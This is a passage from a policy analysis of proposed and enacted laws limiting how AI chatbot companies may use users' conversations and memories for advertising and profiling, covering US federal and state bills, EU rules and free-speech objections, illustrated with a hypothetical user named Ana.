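Winters and colleagues issued a revised bill in June 2026. They kept the advertising ban and the definition of an advertisement, but replaced the limit on profiling with a limit on "emotional profiling", meaning processing that infers a user's emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities. They may have wanted to spare ordinary personalisation, since under the January version even noticing that someone prefers short answers could count as classifying her behaviour. But the change weakens the bill against advertising. The January version probably covered the label "impulsive spender", which the June version covers only if a court treats it as a vulnerability.

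The June summary describes the new clause as a limit on creating or using emotional profiles "without consent". The clause has no consent exception, so a legislator who relied on the summary would misunderstand the clause. The revision also gives users access to the personal data a company holds about them, as well as their chat logs, and adds duties to protect minors from emotional dependence and compulsive use.

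The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), introduced on 9 July, turns the model into a federal bill. A company could build a profile of a user's behaviour but could use it only as needed to fulfil an express request. The bill also adds a right to have chat logs and personal data deleted. This would help Ana, who currently has to delete a memory separately from the conversation it came from.

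| | January model bill | June model bill | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ads from chat logs | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Profiling beyond an express request | Banned for personality and behaviour | Banned for emotional characteristics and vulnerabilities | Allowed, but the company may not use the results |
| Training on adults' conversations | With consent | With consent | With consent |
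| Limit on keeping chat logs | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Damages per privacy violation, if greater than actual losses | $5,000 | $5,000 | Up to $10,000 |

Under the federal bill, a court could multiply the award by up to five if the company broke the law knowingly or wilfully. The Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and state officials could also enforce it. States could keep any law that protected users at least as well.

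### Where the proposals stand

Utah has had a narrower ban since May 2025. Its law, HB 452, covers chatbots that a company presents as able to provide mental health therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. The company may not use what someone types to decide whether to show an ad, what to advertise or how to present it. The model bill's advertising clause closely follows this wording, and its drafters say they borrowed from existing laws where they could. Utah's law, however, explicitly allows a company to use the conversation to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists the law as restricting both advertising within chats and the sharing of chat logs for advertising. The law almost certainly would not cover Ana's budget conversation with a general assistant.

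Most other state laws have different aims. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The law firm ZwillGen (2026) found that these laws share a common core, which requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, respond properly to signs of self-harm and give minors extra protection. That core does not include restrictions on advertising. Gluck and Fryc note that when legislators do limit the sharing of chat logs for advertising, they often protect only minors.

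Bills that would go further are making slow progress. In New Jersey, an Assembly committee approved A5607, which follows the People-First model, on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention. The bill was before the Appropriations Committee in mid-November (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Under it, companies could not sell chat logs, would face limits on using them to target ads or build profiles, and would generally have to delete them after two years. The state could seek penalties of $5,000 per violation. Users could sue only for their actual losses and legal costs, so Ana would have little to claim for an unwanted ad unless it led her to take out a bad loan. EPIC testified in favour of the bill. Arizona legislators have drafted a bill with similar definitions (Arizona Legislature, *chatbot regulations; personal data; requirements*).

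The federal bill's sponsors, Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, are both Democrats, but its supporters range from a teachers' union to the Institute for Family Studies, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 9619 (119th) Legislative Design* records the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where it remained in August. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Opponents are likely to raise free speech objections, but the model bill's drafters say they wrote it to survive constitutional challenges.

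Proposals limited to minors have moved further. By August, Senate committees had approved the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act. The CHATBOT Act would ban targeted advertising that uses minors' data, according to the Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, which opposes the bill.

The Youth AI Privacy Act comes closest to a complete ban on reuse. Once the Federal Trade Commission had written the necessary rules, a company that knew a user was a minor could use what she typed only to answer her during the same session and to find and reduce risks to users. It could not use her words to choose ads, build a profile or train a model, except where the training addressed a safety risk. The assistant also could not remember from one conversation to the next that she had a gluten allergy.

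## The case against limits based on purpose

Most adults would find an assistant much less useful if it forgot them after every session, and opponents of purpose limits begin with this point. Some of their arguments work only against a strict limit on memory, and others only against a ban on advertising.

### Memory as a service to the user

*How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, published in May 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is the fullest current statement of the first argument. ITIF is a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. Its president, Daniel Castro, wrote the report.

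Castro argues that people have more control in practice when they have help sorting through their options, because they face far more information and choice than they have attention for. The cognitive scientist Herbert Simon described this problem decades ago. A tool that remembers its user gives better help and saves her from repeating herself. A rule that required her permission at every step could leave her with less control, because she would spend her time answering prompts.

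Ana's case illustrates this argument. Her separation, rent, debts and perhaps her lost sleep are all part of one problem. A friend who had helped her with the letter would naturally use what she had learned to help with the budget. If the law tied each fact to the task in which Ana mentioned it, she would have to explain her situation again for each new task.

ITIF also distrusts predictions of harm. In the 2000s, campaigners called RFID tags, the small radio chips that shops attached to products, "spy chips". The chips ended up in hotel keycards and contactless payment cards, and most people stopped worrying about them. Surveys find that people are concerned about their data but keep adopting personalised services. ITIF would therefore "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself". It wants regulators to pursue fraud, discrimination and manipulation, and users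 to be able to see, change, delete and move what a company remembers.

The best reply is that these benefits come from using memory to help the user and don't depend on advertisers. ITIF itself distinguishes "assistive" personalisation from promotional personalisation, and argues that AI is moving towards the former. A legislature could write that distinction into law. Ana's assistant could still use its memory of her debts to help her, and she would lose only the lender's ad.

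The history in the report also supports the case for limits. A Netscape engineer developed cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, so that online shops could remember what was in a customer's basket. Companies soon used them for advertising and for tracking people's behaviour. People had good reasons to want their baskets remembered, but those reasons did not apply to the tracking.

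Adoption is also weak evidence of what people want, because they choose whole products. If Ana uses ChatGPT because it writes good letters, she puts up with the ads but doesn't necessarily want them. Some of the harms people feared from RFID may have been avoided partly because campaigners and regulators made the worst uses unattractive.

The argument is stronger against a strict limit on memory. Legislators could avoid this objection by defining the permitted purpose broadly, as helping the user, but the assistant could then still allude to Ana's separation in her job application.

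### Uses that nobody could name in advance

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier made a different argument in *Big Data* (2013), a popular book about analyzing very large datasets. They wrote that much of the value of data lies in uses nobody imagined when collecting it. One of their main examples is Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how flu was spreading. People searching for cough medicine did not have that purpose in mind, and Google could not practically have gone back to ask hundreds of millions of people for permission.

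They proposed to hold companies accountable for how they use data instead of relying on consent when the data is collected. A company planning a new use would first assess how it might affect the people concerned. Regulators would let low-risk uses go ahead with few or standard safeguards, and would set rules for assessing riskier uses and reducing the danger. The company would not need fresh consent, but it would be liable if it assessed the risks carelessly or failed to apply the safeguards. It would also have to delete the data eventually. Under this system, OpenAI would have to show that it had dealt properly with the risks of advertising loans to people in debt, but not that advertising was compatible with the purpose for which Ana shared her budget.

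Tal Zarsky, an Israeli legal scholar, applied a similar criticism to the GDPR in *Incompatible* (2017). Analysts often explore data without knowing what they will find, so they cannot specify a purpose beforehand in any useful detail. Zarsky predicted that either many of the GDPR's provisions would become irrelevant in practice, or companies would follow them and do worse analysis, without necessarily giving Europeans more privacy. He also doubted that the law could keep sensitive data in a separate category, since analysts can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. For example, if Ana regularly wrote to her assistant at four in the morning, it could guess that she has insomnia.

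In *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* (2016), the Dutch scholars Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins proposed dropping the GDPR's separate purpose test. At each stage, from collecting data to using, reusing and destroying them, a company would instead need a legitimate interest that justified the effect on people.

Moerel and Prins's test could sometimes protect Ana better than the current rule, which might allow the assistant to pitch her a loan if the company's stated purpose were as broad as personalising responses. Under their test, a regulator would ask directly whether the company's interest in promoting the loan outweighed Ana's interest in honest advice.

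The technology industry has extended this argument to AI. *GDPR & AI*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that developers cannot foresee how a general-purpose model will be used when they train it. It asks regulators to accept "developing and building a general purpose AI model" as a sufficient purpose. The European Commission has since proposed loosening some GDPR rules.

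These arguments fit assistant memory less well than they fit large research datasets. An assistant's provider is in regular contact with its users and can ask them when it thinks of a new use, as OpenAI has promised to do in Europe before personalising ads. The GDPR's allowance for research and statistics might well cover a project such as Flu Trends. *GDPR & AI* is about training. It says that users determine a system's purposes once it is in service, and it calls for safeguards and user controls at that stage, which is when memory operates.

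Advertising was also a foreseeable use. The Information, a technology news site, observed that people had long expected ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI could have told users years ago that it might one day use their conversations for advertising.

Unexpected uses are not always good, either. Google Flu Trends later became a standard warning about big data. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that it had predicted more than twice the actual proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness.

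Replacing the purpose test with an assessment of risks or interests also has a practical weakness, because the company would usually make the first assessment itself and has money at stake. Ana could more easily show that OpenAI had promised to use information about her debts only for her budget than that it had weighed her interests badly. Moerel and Prins's test would still need to consider what people were told, since a new use is harder to justify when it surprises them.

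### Who pays for the free version

OpenAI defends advertising as a way to give more people access. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that ads would let people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put it more bluntly in Davos a few days later, saying the company's mission was not "for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

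Most people who use ChatGPT do not pay for it. In early December 2026, it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. In February, eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) put the total at about 900 million, with more than 50 million consumer subscribers.

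Many paying users can also see ads. According to The Information, OpenAI forecast at the start of the year that 112 million people would subscribe to Go, which carries ads, and that the number of Plus subscribers, who don't see ads, would fall by 80 percent to about 9 million. OpenAI hoped that showing ads to more people would earn it more than Plus subscriptions had.

Advertising revenue has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced at the end of August that ads were bringing in $1 billion a year at the current rate. Sarah Friar later said that the rate had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These figures project a short period over twelve months, so a rate measured just after one of the busiest shopping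 days of the year probably overstates annual revenue.

Ads still pay for only a small part of what OpenAI does. The company's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Advertising at the pre-holiday rate would be about 4 percent of that, or less than $2 a year for each of the 1.1 billion people who don't pay. Forlini also cites a report that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, so for now investors and other customers are paying for much of the free service.

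The funding argument is therefore mainly about future revenue. OpenAI has projected $110 billion through 2030 from people who do not subscribe, though The Information presumes that this includes income from shopping as well as ads. Even if OpenAI earns only half that amount, losing it could lead to tighter limits on the free plan, which would most affect people who cannot afford a subscription.

However, a limit on the use of memory would still allow contextual advertising. OpenAI planned its first ad test around contextual ads, and later thought it was worth entering Europe with only non-personalised ads.

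OpenAI does not say how much of its advertising revenue depends on past chats and memories, so nobody outside the company can calculate what a limit would cost. Studies of ordinary websites differ widely on how much ad revenue depends on tracking. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) found that a publisher earned only about 4 percent more from an ad when the visitor's cookie was available. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that ads shown to people who had opted out of behavioural targeting brought in 52 percent less.

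The loss might be smaller for an assistant, because people tell it what they want in much more detail than they tell a news site. When Ana asks for a budget and lists her debts, last month's letter adds little that a lender could use. Memory is worth more to advertisers when the current conversation has nothing to do with buying anything. If Ana asks for help with a poem, OpenAI could learn only from stored information that she might want a loan. A limit on memory would cost the company some of these ad sales, and these are the ads Ana would be least likely to expect.

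OpenAI could currently absorb even a large loss of ad revenue. If personalisation accounted for half of all ad revenue at the pre-holiday rate, giving it up would cost the company about 2 percent of its total revenue. But supporters of the People-First bill cannot use this argument, because the bill also bans contextual ads, and advertisers would probably pay much less for the few kinds of ads it still allows.

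### The First Amendment

In the United States, a ban on using conversations for advertising also faces a constitutional problem. The First Amendment protects advertising, though courts usually give it less protection than political speech. The leading case on data and marketing is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011).

The case concerned the records pharmacies keep of which doctor prescribed which drug. Pharmacies sold these records, without the patients' names, to data companies such as IMS Health, which produced reports on individual doctors' prescribing habits. Drug manufacturers used the reports to decide which doctors their sales representatives should visit and what to tell them. In 2007 Vermont passed a law requiring the doctor's consent before pharmacies could sell the records or allow their use for marketing, and before drug manufacturers could use them for marketing. Researchers and many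 others could still get the records.

Vermont's law was thus a kind of purpose limit, and the Supreme Court struck it down six to three. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, objected that the law singled out one kind of message, marketing, and one kind of speaker, drug manufacturers. Vermont therefore had to show at least that the law directly served a substantial public interest and was properly designed to do so.

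The Court rejected both of Vermont's main justifications. The state said the law protected doctors' privacy, but it allowed pharmacies to share the records with almost anyone except marketers. The state also wanted to reduce spending on expensive brand-name drugs by making sales visits less effective, but the Court held that a state may not restrict truthful speech because it fears the speech will persuade people. The consent exception did not make the law constitutional, because a doctor who refused consent would keep the records from marketers but not from the users Vermont favoured. In dissent, Justice Breyer called the law ordinary business regulation with only a modest effect on speech.

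The People-First bill's advertising clause looks similar. A company could use Ana's conversation to answer her, and to train a model if she consented, but not to choose an ad. The bill also exempts a company's promotion of its own products, so it treats one advertiser better than another, as does Utah's law on mental health chatbots. Such exceptions invite a legal challenge, but they may not invalidate a whole law. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court removed an unconstitutional exception from a ban on automated calls and left the ban in force.

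Supporters can point to differences from the Vermont case. Ana's conversation was private and about her own life, whereas the Vermont records described how doctors did their jobs. Vermont also wanted to weaken a particular sales message that competed with its own. The People-First bill is meant to protect what people confide, and it does not favour one view of loans over another.

Kennedy also wrote in *Sorrell* that Vermont could have made a stronger privacy case by allowing the records' sale or disclosure only in a few narrow, well-justified circumstances, and gave the federal health privacy law as an example. The Youth AI Privacy Act comes close to this model, since it lets a company use a minor's words only to answer her and for safety. Under that reasoning, a law is easier to defend if it restricts many uses and not just advertising, but such a law is also more likely to take away the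 continuity that ITIF values.

In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act already lets credit bureaus provide reports on consumers only for listed purposes, such as deciding whether to lend to them. In *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on selling marketing lists drawn from credit files, reasoning that such lists concern private matters and so deserve less free speech protection. But that decision came ten years before *Sorrell*, so it gives supporters of purpose limits only limited help.

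Drafters can also require consent. Maine prohibits internet providers from using or selling information such as browsing history unless the customer agrees. Providers sued, relying partly on *Sorrell*, but a federal judge refused in 2020 to rule against the law at an early stage, and the providers later dropped the case. A law that lets Ana decide who may use her conversations is easier to present as protecting her privacy than one that overrides her decision. A ban that users can't waive, which some advocates prefer, is therefore probably at greater risk in court than a rule requiring consent.

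### Costs and competition

Privacy rules can also help the companies they are meant to restrain. ITIF argues that large companies can pay more easily than start-ups for the lawyers and engineers needed to follow the GDPR's rules on purpose, consent and data collection. The purpose rule may give large companies a further advantage, because a company with many products can state one broad purpose and move information among those products, while a small company that depends on data from partners has to justify each transfer.

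Some evidence for this comes from the web. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. Shortly after the GDPR took effect in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer of these companies, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated, largely because Google and Facebook gained relative to their competitors. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted longer in advertising. ITIF makes the same claim about concentration but cites a study of a different rule, App Tracking Transparency, which Apple imposed on apps on its devices.

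An advertising ban could also give Google an advantage over other assistant providers. Its advertising business is worth $265 billion a year, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026), and it could use that income to offer Gemini free and without ads. Two days before OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app. OpenAI has no comparable business to fund a free assistant, and a start-up would have even fewer resources.

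But a strict purpose limit would also reduce an advantage the largest companies have. Google can connect Gemini to what its other services hold about a person, which no newcomer can match. It could do less of this if each service could use information only for the purpose the person shared it for. For similar reasons, the EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent. The effect on competition depends on whether regulators accept a purpose as broad as "improving our services".

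Compliance costs also depend on how a rule is written. A small company can comply with a flat ban on using conversations to choose ads by leaving them out of ad selection, and an assistant that carries no ads would have almost nothing to change. The GDPR's test of compatible purposes requires legal judgement about each new use. The alternatives proposed by Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier and by Moerel and Prins would too, because a company would have to assess risks or weigh interests each time. A start-up would find this legal work harder to afford than Google would.

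## The case for regulating influence, loyalty or retention instead

Some critics of purpose limits want stronger legal protection for users. They think purpose is the wrong thing to regulate, because a company can exploit a user without using her information for any undeclared purpose. It can steer her while giving the help she asked for, choose an ad based on the current conversation, or predict her weak points with a model trained on other people's chats.

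### Ways around a purpose limit

Steering is the hardest to catch. A company whose stated purpose is personalising responses can arguably let the assistant pitch the consolidation loan while it works on Ana's budget. Even a limit based on Ana's own purpose might not help her, because she listed her debts to get advice about them, and the pitch looks like such advice.

A limit on memory would also not restrict contextual ads, which are based on the current conversation, even if Ana had just written that she needed £600 by Friday. The GDPR's purpose rule does cover what she has just typed, but a company can list advertising among its purposes before she starts typing.

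Trained models raise a different problem. A company could gather a million conversations about money, record which users later took out a loan, and train a model to predict this from their words. The model might learn that people who have recently separated respond well to talk of peace of mind. Even if the company then deleted every conversation, a new user who mentioned a separation in her first message would get the peace-of-mind pitch, although the company had no file on her. She couldn't protect herself by clearing her memories or opting out of training, because other people supplied the data. Persuasion experiments would be needed to measure how much more effective such a model would make a pitch.

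### Purpose limits for trained models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), a philosopher and a legal scholar in Germany, propose extending purpose limitation to trained models in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. In their example from medical research, patients agree to let researchers use their voice recordings to build a model that detects depression. The GDPR protects personal data, so it may not apply once the researchers have anonymised the recordings and trained the model. An employer could then use the model to screen job applicants, or an insurer could use it to set premiums.

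Under their proposal, whoever trains a model would have to state its purpose, and nobody could use it for anything else. In a German version, *KI Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) add that this purpose must be compatible with the purposes for which the training data were collected. If OpenAI trained a model on budget conversations to produce better budgets, it could not later use that model to match lenders with people in debt. Unlike a rule about each person's data, this would protect the new user even though none of her data went into the model.

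The proposal works best for models with a narrow purpose, but the model behind an assistant has a very broad one. The technology industry has already asked regulators to accept "building a general-purpose model" as a sufficient purpose. If they do, a company could lawfully use the same model to give advice and sell loans. A company could also tell users from the start that it will train advertising models on their conversations, so that the purposes match. The proposal would therefore prevent companies from reusing a model without telling users, but they could still build a manipulative one if they disclosed its purpose.

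### Duties of loyalty

Another approach is to regulate the relationship between the company and the user. The law already does this for doctors, lawyers and trustees, who are fiduciaries and must act in the interests of the people who rely on them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued that some online companies should have similar duties because they invite people to trust them and know far more about their users than the users know about them. Balkin would require these companies to be careful with people's data, keep it confidential and not use it against the people it describes. Their duties would be narrower than a doctor's, and they could still make money from advertising.

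Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would prohibit companies from processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Covering design matters for assistants because a company can decide how hard an assistant promotes a product without using anyone's stored data.

Under a duty of loyalty, a court would ask whether the assistant was acting in Ana's interest when it recommended the loan. If the loan would reduce her interest payments and she could afford it, a loyal adviser might recommend it too. But if the assistant recommended it over a cheaper one because the lender paid the company, the company would have breached its duty. The duty would apply whether the assistant learned about her debts last month, read about them a minute ago or inferred them with a trained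 model, so it would cover the cases that a purpose limit misses.

But a company could dispute what Ana's best interests are. It might argue that ads serve her because they pay for her free assistant. Legislators can make the duty more precise, though usually by narrowing it. The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018 and Congress has not passed, would have prohibited companies from benefiting from users' data at the users' expense if the company could foresee material physical or financial harm, or if a reasonable user would find the use unexpected and highly offensive. A bad loan might meet the first test, but an ordinary labelled ad for a fair loan probably wouldn't meet either.

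Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen attacked the whole idea of treating companies as fiduciaries for their users in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their main example was Facebook, whose directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and which makes nearly all its money by collecting data and selling advertisers access to people's attention. A doctor can do well financially by treating patients well, but Facebook would have to give up much of its revenue to put its users first. Khan and Pozen concluded that directors could not reconcile a serious duty to users with their existing duties, while a duty mild enough to avoid the conflict would change little. They also feared that the proposal would distract legislators from stronger measures, such as breaking up the largest companies or restricting their business models.

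Balkin replied in 2020 that directors already have to obey the law even when this costs shareholders money. A company cannot dump toxic waste just because dumping is cheaper, and a statute protecting users would bind directors in the same way. This seems right as a matter of company law, but it doesn't answer the practical worry that a company with a lot of advertising revenue at stake will interpret a vague duty as narrowly as it can and spend years defending that interpretation in court.

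The conflict may be less severe at some AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so it gives Ana no rights. How a company makes its money probably matters more. One that makes its money from subscriptions has less reason to steer her towards a lender, though it may still want to keep her talking or sell her a more expensive plan.

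### Regulating harm and risk

Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, thinks the law should protect people in proportion to the harm and risk that a use of data creates. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he criticised laws that give extra protection to listed categories of sensitive data. He argued that the lists are arbitrary and, like Zarsky, that companies can get around them by inferring the sensitive information from other data.

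He was criticizing the special treatment of sensitive data, but much of his argument also applies to purpose limitation. The GDPR classes Ana's insomnia as sensitive data, yet an assistant that uses it to suggest a quiet hotel room does her little harm. Her debts aren't classed as sensitive, but an assistant that uses them to sell her a bad loan could cost her thousands. Similarly, a use of data can be harmless even if it is new, and ruinous even if the company declared it in advance.

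Solove's approach resembles ITIF's preference for regulating harmful outcomes instead of memory, but Solove also includes risk, so a regulator could act before anyone was hurt.

California adopted a law of this kind for children on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Chatbot companies must assess the risks to children, show what they did to reduce them and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press). According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. The audit partly answers the objection that companies would be assessing their own risks.

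However, harm can be hard to prove afterwards. Ana would need evidence that she would have turned the loan down, or found a better one, if the assistant hadn't mentioned her sleep. She can't compare her conversation with one that never took place, and it's hard to compare with other people's because the assistant words its advice differently for each of them. A purpose limit avoids this problem because a regulator only has to show that the company used the information for a purpose other than the one she shared it for.

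### Rules against manipulation

The European Union already prohibits some forms of manipulation, regardless of where the information used came from. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans "aggressive" practices by businesses towards consumers, including undue influence. A business exerts undue influence when it uses a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. To decide whether a practice is aggressive, a court considers whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

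That fits Ana's case fairly well. A shop assistant would not usually know that a customer had separated from her husband and hadn't slept for a month, but her AI assistant may have both facts on file. A company could object that only software had processed her misfortune and nobody there was aware of it, but her memory file would be useful evidence against that objection. The directive's usual test is how a practice would affect an average consumer, which is awkward to apply when the company makes a different pitch to each person. In 2021 guidance, the European Commission said that for highly personalised practices the test could even consider the one person concerned.

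Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems from using purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make informed decisions. It also bans them from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's "specific social or economic situation". Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company need not have intended either effect.

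Ana's debts could count as an economic situation. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 give the example of a system that targets people in severe financial difficulty with ads for predatory financial products. But insomnia is not obviously a disability, and a recent separation is not on the list. The recitals, which explain how to read the Act, add that ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation. A loan at a ruinous interest rate might therefore breach Article 5, while one that cost Ana a few hundred euros more than necessary probably would not. Article 5 is unlikely to cover manipulation that costs many people a small amount each.

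The Commission wants to fill some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. In 2024 it reviewed EU consumer law and found that the law dealt poorly with addictive design, deceptive interfaces and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text before it could become law.

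In the United States, rules of this kind mostly protect minors. Washington State restricts "manipulative engagement techniques", such as telling a child she has to buy something to continue her relationship with a chatbot, according to IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*. This rule would apply even if the chatbot remembered nothing about her.

### Whether the EU's ban on sensitive ads covers ChatGPT

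The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, has a simpler rule. Article 26(3) bans online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses special-category data. People cannot waive this ban, whereas the GDPR lets a company use such data with the person's explicit consent. If the ban applied to ChatGPT, OpenAI could not use a memory of Ana's insomnia to show her a mattress ad, even if she had opted in to personalised ads.

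The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act on 31 August 2026 as a very large online search engine, a category that until then contained only Google Search and Bing. It reasoned that ChatGPT answers people's queries partly by searching the web. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

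This classification probably puts ChatGPT's ads outside the ban. The ban is in Article 26, in a part of the Act that applies to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for their users and distribute it to the public. Facebook does this with posts, but ChatGPT shows Ana's budget only to Ana. The duties for very large search engines are in another part, which doesn't repeat the ban. The prohibition on showing minors ads based on profiling also applies only to online platforms.

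Someone could argue that ChatGPT is also partly a platform, since the Commission called it a hybrid service. A public directory of chatbots made by users might meet the definition. Even then, the ban would most naturally apply to ads in the directory, not to ads under private conversations. If Meta began using AI chats to choose Facebook ads in the EU, it could not use conversations about health, even with consent. Oddly, the Digital Services Act doesn't clearly stop OpenAI from using such conversations to choose ads shown below the chat itself.

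Other parts of the Act do apply to ChatGPT's ads. By the end of December 2026, OpenAI must comply with the rules for very large services, which require it to assess the serious risks its service creates, including risks to privacy and consumer protection, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Act requires companies to consider how they select ads, so the Commission could press OpenAI to keep health information out of ad selection. OpenAI must also publish a searchable archive of ads that shows the main criteria for targeting particular groups. Researchers might learn from it that a lender had targeted people asking about debt, but not which memories the software had used.

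### New York's twelve-hour rule

Legislators can also limit how long a company may keep or use what people say. A company can't use deleted information for any purpose, and a regulator can check how old information is more easily than why a company used it. The People-First bill has a five-year limit on chat logs, but most of the useful or intrusive ways an assistant uses its memory occur well within five years. New York has chosen a far shorter period for children, although it limits how long information can be used, not how long it can be stored.

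Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bars companies from providing twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature to people under 18. Most concern what a chatbot says, such as flattery, claims to be human or encouragement to self-harm, but one concerns memory. A chatbot may not use information about the user's health or well-being, or "matters personal to the user", that it got from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

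This rule is meant to limit influence. Supporters worry that a chatbot that remembers a child's troubles will seem like a friend. New York's 2025 law on AI companions already treated remembering earlier conversations as one mark of a simulated relationship, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead*. The January draft of the new law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), listed the memory clause among ways to simulate companionship. The final version makes the clause a separate prohibition, so it is harder for a company to defend a use of memory as unrelated to companionship.

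Public descriptions of the law have blurred the difference between using information and keeping it. At the signing, Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed "to keep sensitive information" about a minor's health (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). But the memory clause doesn't require companies to delete anything, so a company could store a child's disclosures for years as long as the chatbot didn't use them.

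The law also extends well beyond companion apps to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and adapts its responses, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It exempts tools used inside a business. It also exempts tools for customer service and for research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot discuss anything else.

The clause will affect adults too, because a company may provide the listed features only after it has checked that the user is an adult, and her word is not enough. If Ana lived in New York and hadn't proved her age, her assistant could not use what she had said about her separation when she came back a week later for help answering her landlord. On its face, the clause would also stop a company from using personal matters from old chats to choose her ads, though the company might argue that its ad software is not a feature of the chatbot. The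 law sets a strict and more conventional purpose limit on information from the age check. A company may use it only to determine the person's age and must generally delete it straight afterwards.

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, of how the memory rule could go wrong. A child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law appears to prohibit the chatbot from using the allergy to warn the child, because it is physical health information that the child provided more than twelve hours earlier. There is no exception for safety, and neither the child nor a parent can consent to the use.

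The chatbot could still warn that the bar is dangerous for anyone with a peanut allergy, or ask whether the child has any allergies. Either would probably be enough if the child asked about the ingredients, but not if the child asked for a list of good snacks and the chatbot had no reason to mention peanuts. A parent might be able to enter the allergy in the account settings, because the rule covers only information acquired "from the user". For the same reason, the rule might not cover what a company learned about a child from other companies.

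Brinsa notes that the law doesn't define a session. If the child closes the app and reopens it ten minutes later, that may count as a new session, and the assistant could no longer use what the child said about the allergy. If the child continues the same conversation the next morning, the message about the allergy may still be on the screen. Applications normally give the model the whole conversation, so the company would have to remove that message or instruct the model to ignore it.

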